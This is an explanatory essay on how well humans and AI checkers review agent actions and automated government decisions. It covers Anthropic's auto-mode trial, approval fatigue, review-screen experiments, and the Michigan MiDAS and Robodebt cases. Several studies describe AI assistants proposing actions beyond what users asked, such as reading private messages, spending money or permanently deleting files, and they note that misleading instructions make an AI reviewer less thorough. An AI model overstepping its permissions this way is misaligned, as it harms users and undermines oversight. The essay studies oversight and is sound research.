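V is the time spent checking and κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find a fault. If the retailer's reviewer catches half of all faults in 33 seconds, κ is about 0.8 minutes. Suppose a missed fault costs 80 minutes more staff time than a caught one, and let q be the share of requests that are harmful. Each extra minute of checking then saves q × 80 × e^(−V/κ) ÷ κ minutes on average. The reviewer should stop when that falls to one minute, which happens at

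V = κ × ln(80q ÷ κ)

If fewer than 1% of flagged actions are harmful, the formula gives a negative review time, which means checking isn't worth the time. About 8% of the retailer's flagged actions are harmful, so the reviewer should spend about 1.7 minutes on each and would catch 88% of the harmful ones. But a reviewer who believed that only 0.8% were harmful would approve every action without reading it.

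The model assumes that reviewers weigh the benefits of checking against its drawbacks. Lijo tested it only on an AI reviewer, which checked drafts containing nine figures each. When its instructions made errors seem ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it was given the true rate. So a company can also make an AI reviewer less thorough by telling it that errors are very rare.

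### People against auto mode

Anthropic's trial put people in conditions where this research predicts they will do badly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for the trial. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not that the study was about approvals. The vendor recorded each tester's answer to the one dangerous command planted in the session, and Anthropic compared it with auto mode's decision on the same command.

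The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Anthropic also counted the cases where they disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to auto mode's, so the commands it missed were probably harder for people too. Using both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, which is little support for the argument that human review helps because people notice faults that models miss.

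The testers' catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17% of dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, though some of the drop could arise because testers who click through prompts without reading them reach the fiftieth sooner.

The 13.6% catch rate may not hold for programmers in general. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose and were probably keen to finish. A programmer might look harder at a command that could delete a month of their own work. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful than usual.

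Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. It chose commands that were clearly dangerous, which suits a checker trained to recognise them. An early version of auto mode did far worse on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests. Catch rates alone also can't show which reviewer is better, because a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%. Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for these objections to explain fully.

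### Prompts, plans and harm in real use

Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before starting a task. Anthropic infers that people read plans and click through prompts. That is probably right, but people may also reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently, whereas they seldom have reason to refuse a safe command.

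Still, the comparison suggests that it is more useful to ask people to review plans than to answer individual prompts. Plans come up less often, and their readers usually have an opinion about them. The retailer's manager might learn little from approving 60 separate price changes, but would probably object to a plan to multiply every price by 100.

Anthropic also looked for harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. An AI model graded each session for how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm meant damage at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Actions that caused serious harm and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

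This is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose their own mode. Those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions from users who agreed to share their data, so they don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use. But these people were working on their own projects, and the result was in the same direction as the trial's.

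### What the reviewer sees

Reviewers do much better when the screen gives them something to judge. Hossain and colleagues divided their 80 volunteers equally among four screens. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests from an agent, six harmful and six sound.

The plain prompt gave a short description of the action, and the second screen added the action's exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth had the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined consequence in one place. In the invoice example, this screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer still had to decide whether that broke the user's rules.

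| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Sound requests refused | Questions about the request answered correctly | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving reviewers the facts. The effect of the last step, going from the log to the combined consequence, is much less certain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that this step cut harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a cut of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Each screen had only 20 volunteers, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance.

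With the better screen, reviewers also refuse more sound actions and take longer. Suppose the retailer's reviewer did as well as these volunteers on the 109 actions flagged each day, nine of them harmful. With the combined consequence in place of the plain prompt, the reviewer would stop 6.8 harmful actions a day instead of about four, but would also refuse 14 sound actions instead of eight and spend an hour on review instead of half an hour. That is about two more wrongly refused requests and 11 more minutes of work for each extra harmful action stopped. For refunds this seems worthwhile, since a customer can ask again.

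Seeing the combined consequence did not help volunteers catch the faults most like a cascade. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved seven of 30 harmful requests with the log and seven of 30 with the combined consequence. Hossain and colleagues think one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and suggest drawing a map of it.

### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

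A clearer display can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and lists each step it takes. In their first study, 12 participants used it for everyday tasks, such as calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 answers to that question were wrong, even though participants could read every step.

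The researchers then built a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. A green tick marks a requirement as met. Another 12 people used the old display and the new one to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
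| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came entirely from accepting two more right answers. The time saved is also uncertain because so few people took part.

The extra confidence is easier to explain, because the ticks followed the agent's own reasoning. If that reasoning was wrong about a requirement being met, the display still showed a tick. One participant accepted answers because the steps, requirements and assumptions all "make sense to me". A reviewer who feels sure has no reason to look again, so a display like this could make a missed fault last longer. Hossain and colleagues' screen avoids part of the problem because its facts come from a record of the agent's actions rather than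 from its reasoning.

Reviewers may find more faults when they can ask questions than when they are simply shown more information. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a paper about research that an AI system had carried out, then gave eight people an hour to find them. Four had only the paper and its code. The other four could also question an "audit agent", an AI model with access to the full record of the research. The people with the audit agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors each. Of the four without it, one found one error and three found none.

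That is a very large difference, but four people per group is too few to tell how large the benefit is. The audit group also had records that the others lacked, so the result doesn't show how much the agent itself contributed. Of the 33 errors the group reported, 19 were not ones the researchers had planted, though some may have been genuine. Participants still had to check the agent's claims. In one session it reported a numerical error, then withdrew the claim after a participant pointed to a figure that contradicted it.

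### When people overrule a correct warning

A reviewer can also see exactly what an agent proposes and let it go ahead anyway. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. The user's requests called for 11 of the 18 actions the assistant proposed. The other seven went too far, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

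One group reviewed all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of those that went too far. For another group, an AI model approved eight actions and asked people to review the other ten, which included all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9%. Cutting the number of prompts from 18 to ten therefore didn't make people stricter.

The model flagged ten actions, including all seven excessive ones and three that the user needed. Blocking all ten would have stopped every excessive action, but also the three needed ones. Asking people let most of those three through, along with almost half of the excessive actions. Auto mode instead blocks an action before it involves the user.

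A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and the group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that came up and blocked fewer overall than the other groups, but felt just as much in control. Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, so this comparison is less reliable than the other one.

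Some of these approvals were probably choices rather than mistakes. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 12 also let it permanently delete an old timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

### Why the catch rates differ

The trials gave reviewers very different jobs:

| Trial | What people saw | How common faults were | What people were doing | Faults caught |
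|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A command | One per session | Coding, unaware that approvals mattered | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | A short description | Half of requests | Approving or refusing requests | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined consequence | The outcome and the evidence for it | Half of requests | Approving or refusing requests | 75.8% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, either display | A record of the agent's work | Half of answers | Deciding whether answers were right | 54% |
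| Yan, every action approved | A plain description | 7 of 18 actions | Supervising an assistant | 59.6% |

The faults also differed, so the table alone doesn't show the effect of any one condition. Hossain and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the display, because they changed only the screen, and the catch rate rose by 31 percentage points.

A rough calculation suggests that rarity matters at least as much. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, the odds of a miss (misses divided by catches) rose about 5.7 times, from 7/93 to 30/70, when targets became rare. With the plain prompt, the odds of approving a harmful request were 55/45. Multiplying those odds by 5.7 gives a catch rate of about 13%, almost the same as in Anthropic's trial. The close match is partly luck, since searching a picture is not much like judging a command. But the calculation shows that the two results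 needn't conflict, and that a reviewer who does well when half of the requests are harmful may do badly when hardly any are.

The effect of knowing to look for faults is harder to isolate, because the trials that asked people to find faults also contained many of them. People seem to notice very little when nobody warns them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) observed 303 people doing ordinary tasks with a compromised agent, and only 8.6% realised that something was wrong.

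Faults will usually still be rare after a company gives its reviewers a better screen. Applying the same multiplier to the combined consequence lowers its catch rate from 76% to about 35%. Hossain and colleagues want future trials to vary how often harmful requests appear, which would let us measure this effect instead of guessing it.

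## Do automated decisions go wrong less often when staff review them?

Reviewers can catch many faults and still leave an organisation no better off if they also overturn sound decisions or apply the same faulty rule as the computer. Two government systems provide evidence from thousands of real decisions. Michigan's accused people of benefit fraud, and Australia's demanded that people repay benefits. Both used fixed rules written by people, not models that had learned from data. Michigan's computer made findings on its own for nearly two years, and Australia's scheme lasted more than four, so staff had far more time to step in than in the crash of 2010.

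### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency started using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. It was meant to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to a University of Michigan explainer (Ford School, 2024). The software looked for discrepancies between claims and other records, and until August 2015 it found some people guilty of fraud and penalized them without anyone checking.

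Some findings came from spreading a person's wages evenly over three months. Suppose a cook earns a total of $6,500 in January and February, loses the job, and claims benefits in March. The employer reports $6,500 for the quarter, which averages $500 a week over 13 weeks, so the cook appears to have worked throughout March while claiming to be unemployed.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The rates below come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The total number of reversals comes from the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. The other two reversal counts are estimates based on the rounded rates.

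| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | About 34,200 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | About 9,900 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 43,928 | 70% |

The 93% error rate that news stories often give for the computer comes from an earlier batch of 22,427 findings, of which the agency reversed 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*.

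In most of the reversed cases, the agency found no intent to commit fraud but still thought it had paid the person too much.

### Why the comparison is not a fair trial

The reversal rate was about half as high when an investigator was involved, but the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. The cases investigators handled may have had better evidence from the start. The review also covered only people who received a penalty, so it left out anyone an investigator had already cleared.

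These two problems make it impossible to work out how many errors the investigators caught. Suppose they kept every correct fraud finding and rejected some of the wrong ones, leaving 44% of the remainder wrong. The share they must have caught depends on how many were wrong before they looked:

| Wrong before the investigator looked | Wrong findings the investigator rejected |
|---|---|
| 85% | 86% |
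| 60% | 48% |
| 44% | None |

The investigators did an excellent job if their cases started out as bad as the computer's, but they may have added nothing if their cases were much better to begin with.

Partway through its review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had checked 14,454 fraud findings made with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of those reversals, or about 4,900, to averaging wages over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. Staff had been involved in every one of these cases, but the findings still relied on the faulty rule. Some of these people may have worked while claiming benefits, because the agency reversed the finding unless an employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often didn't.

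Staff could find the errors when the agency asked them to look again. In 2015, it took back about 8,500 cases waiting for a judge. Of the first 7,328 cases staff rechecked, they upheld only 582 (8%) as fraud, according to FOX 17 (2015). These findings were probably weaker than average because people had challenged them.

Staff have made all the agency's fraud findings since August 2015, but complaints continued. A lawyer quoted in Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) said he still heard every day from people with similar problems. His account doesn't establish the error rate, but mandatory review evidently did not fix everything.

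### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt, Australia's automated debt notice scheme, began with pilots in 2015 and ended in late 2019. A royal commission, a public inquiry, later investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

The welfare department compared the income people had declared with what their employers had told the tax office. It asked them to explain any difference online. If they didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that income evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year:

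assumed income per fortnight = income for the period ÷ fortnights in the period

Suppose a student earns nothing for 13 fortnights while receiving benefits, then finds a job and earns $26,000 over the other 13. The software assumes the student earned $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so it calculates that the department paid too much. The law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight, so the student owes nothing.

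In earlier years, a difference between the two records was only a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for more detailed pay records. Robodebt removed most of this work and left people to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

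Putting staff back into the process would not have been enough to prevent the errors. A manual version the department ran in 2015 also relied on the tax figures when people did not respond. Only about 40% of people made contact in the pilots, so the department could expect to average the tax figures for most of the rest.

Staff who did review cases were poorly equipped to check them. Luke Baker, a review officer until 2017, told the commission that nobody had trained staff to review averaging decisions and that the debts came with no explanation (InDaily, *Centrelink staffer and client last two witnesses at robodebt royal commission*, 2023). A whistleblower said officers were not allowed to check the computer's results against evidence people had already supplied (Self Employed Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*). The commission also found that the people running the scheme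 measured success by reviews completed and money saved, which probably did little to encourage careful checking.

### Warnings that changed nothing

Many people did notice the fault in Robodebt, some of them before it began.

| Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|
| In 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging |
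| In 2016, staff raised concerns about the system | Briefings to the minister left them out |
| In early 2017, the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked about the scheme's legality | Officials misled him, and his report accepted that the system followed the law |
| Tribunal members set aside individual debts because averaging alone could not prove them | The department recalculated those debts and kept using averaging |
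| In August 2018, outside lawyers wrote in draft advice that averaging was not permissible | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
| In September 2019, the Solicitor-General gave similar advice | The government stopped relying solely on averaging that November |

The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) finds that two of the six officials it investigated engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled another department in 2015 while it was preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

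Reviewing cases one by one helped only the people who had appealed to the tribunal. Its members correctly identified a fault that affected hundreds of thousands of people, but correcting it for everyone also required changing the rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) therefore recommends publishing the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommends that the government consider establishing a body to audit such systems, and that managers have a process for responding to concerns from frontline staff.

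### Can human oversight make a bad system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring a person to oversee an algorithm can make matters worse. He examined 41 such policies and argues that people generally can't provide the oversight the policies require, partly because of automation bias. In his view, the requirement still reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and leave the staff who use it to take the blame when it fails.

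Australian minister Bill Shorten later used human oversight to defend the disability agency's automated assessments, which critics had called "Roboplanning". In iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, he rejects the comparison with Robodebt because the agency kept a "human-in-the-loop" who could change the results. The two systems may have been different, but the presence of a person doesn't establish that, as the 44% reversal rate in Michigan shows.

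Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm before they adopt it and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public could then examine the plan and approve or reject it.

The best reply to Green is that weak review may still be better than none. Michigan and Australia did great harm after reducing the role of staff, and an agency that drops a review requirement may keep using the algorithm. Reviewers also do better in some settings than his argument suggests. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors made by an algorithm that helps them screen reports of child neglect and abuse.

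This is a good reason to keep reviewers, but their presence doesn't justify adopting a doubtful system. Robodebt also raises a problem for Green's alternative, because it shows that an outside institution can give false reassurance too. Ministers cited the Ombudsman's report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. Green's public examination would happen before adoption, when a bad rule is easier to stop, but it would still depend on officials describing the rule honestly.

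### What happens when people and AI decide together

Experiments can test the reply to Green more fairly by giving the same task to people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 such experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

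They measured differences with a statistic called Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) ÷ typical spread of scores

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

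Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the difference:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer evidence suggests that the problem is not fading, however. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35).

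The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the result closely matches their earlier result from conventional methods.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The contractor in the flight-booking example, who knows the departure airport, is closer to this arrangement than a clerk who repeats the agent's work. But the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, so the division may not have caused the improvement.

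A reviewer can also correct fewer errors if they tend to make the same mistakes as the AI. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) measures this overlap as a correlation. Suppose an AI system gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong and a person working alone would get 200 wrong. With no correlation, they would both be wrong on 20, so the person could correct up to 80 of the AI's errors. With a correlation of 0.5, they would both be wrong on 80, so the person could correct at most 20. Michigan's investigators would have been even less able to correct the computer's errors if they used the same averaged wages.

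### When review helps on balance

Review improves accuracy only if it corrects more wrong decisions than it spoils right ones. If a is the share of automated decisions that are right, c the reviewer's catch rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share right after review = a + c(1 − a) − fa

The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' trial who saw a plain approval prompt caught 45% of harmful requests and refused 8.3% of sound ones. If reviewers did equally well everywhere, the results would be:

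| Right before review | Right after review |
|---|---|
| 15%, like Michigan's computer-only fraud findings | 52% |
| 73% | 79% |
| 90% | 87% |
| 99.9%, like the hypothetical retailer's agents | 92% |

The break-even point is about 84%. Even mediocre reviewers would greatly improve a system as bad as Michigan's, but they would add errors to one that is usually right. Real reviewers would probably catch fewer faults in the last row, where faults are rare.

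The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but they seldom are. A false fraud finding can do much more harm than a delay in pursuing a real one, and refusing a sound backup does less harm than deleting a database. Experiments that report average accuracy can therefore understate the value of a reviewer who prevents a rare disaster.

If each of the retailer's ten harmful actions a day costs $35, these reviewers would save about $158 a day by checking all 10,000 actions, but they would also refuse around 830 sound ones. Leaving aside their wages, that would be worthwhile only if each wrong refusal cost less than 19 cents. If they checked only the 109 actions that the detector flagged, they would save about $142 a day and refuse about eight sound ones, so review would be worthwhile if each wrong refusal cost less than about $17.
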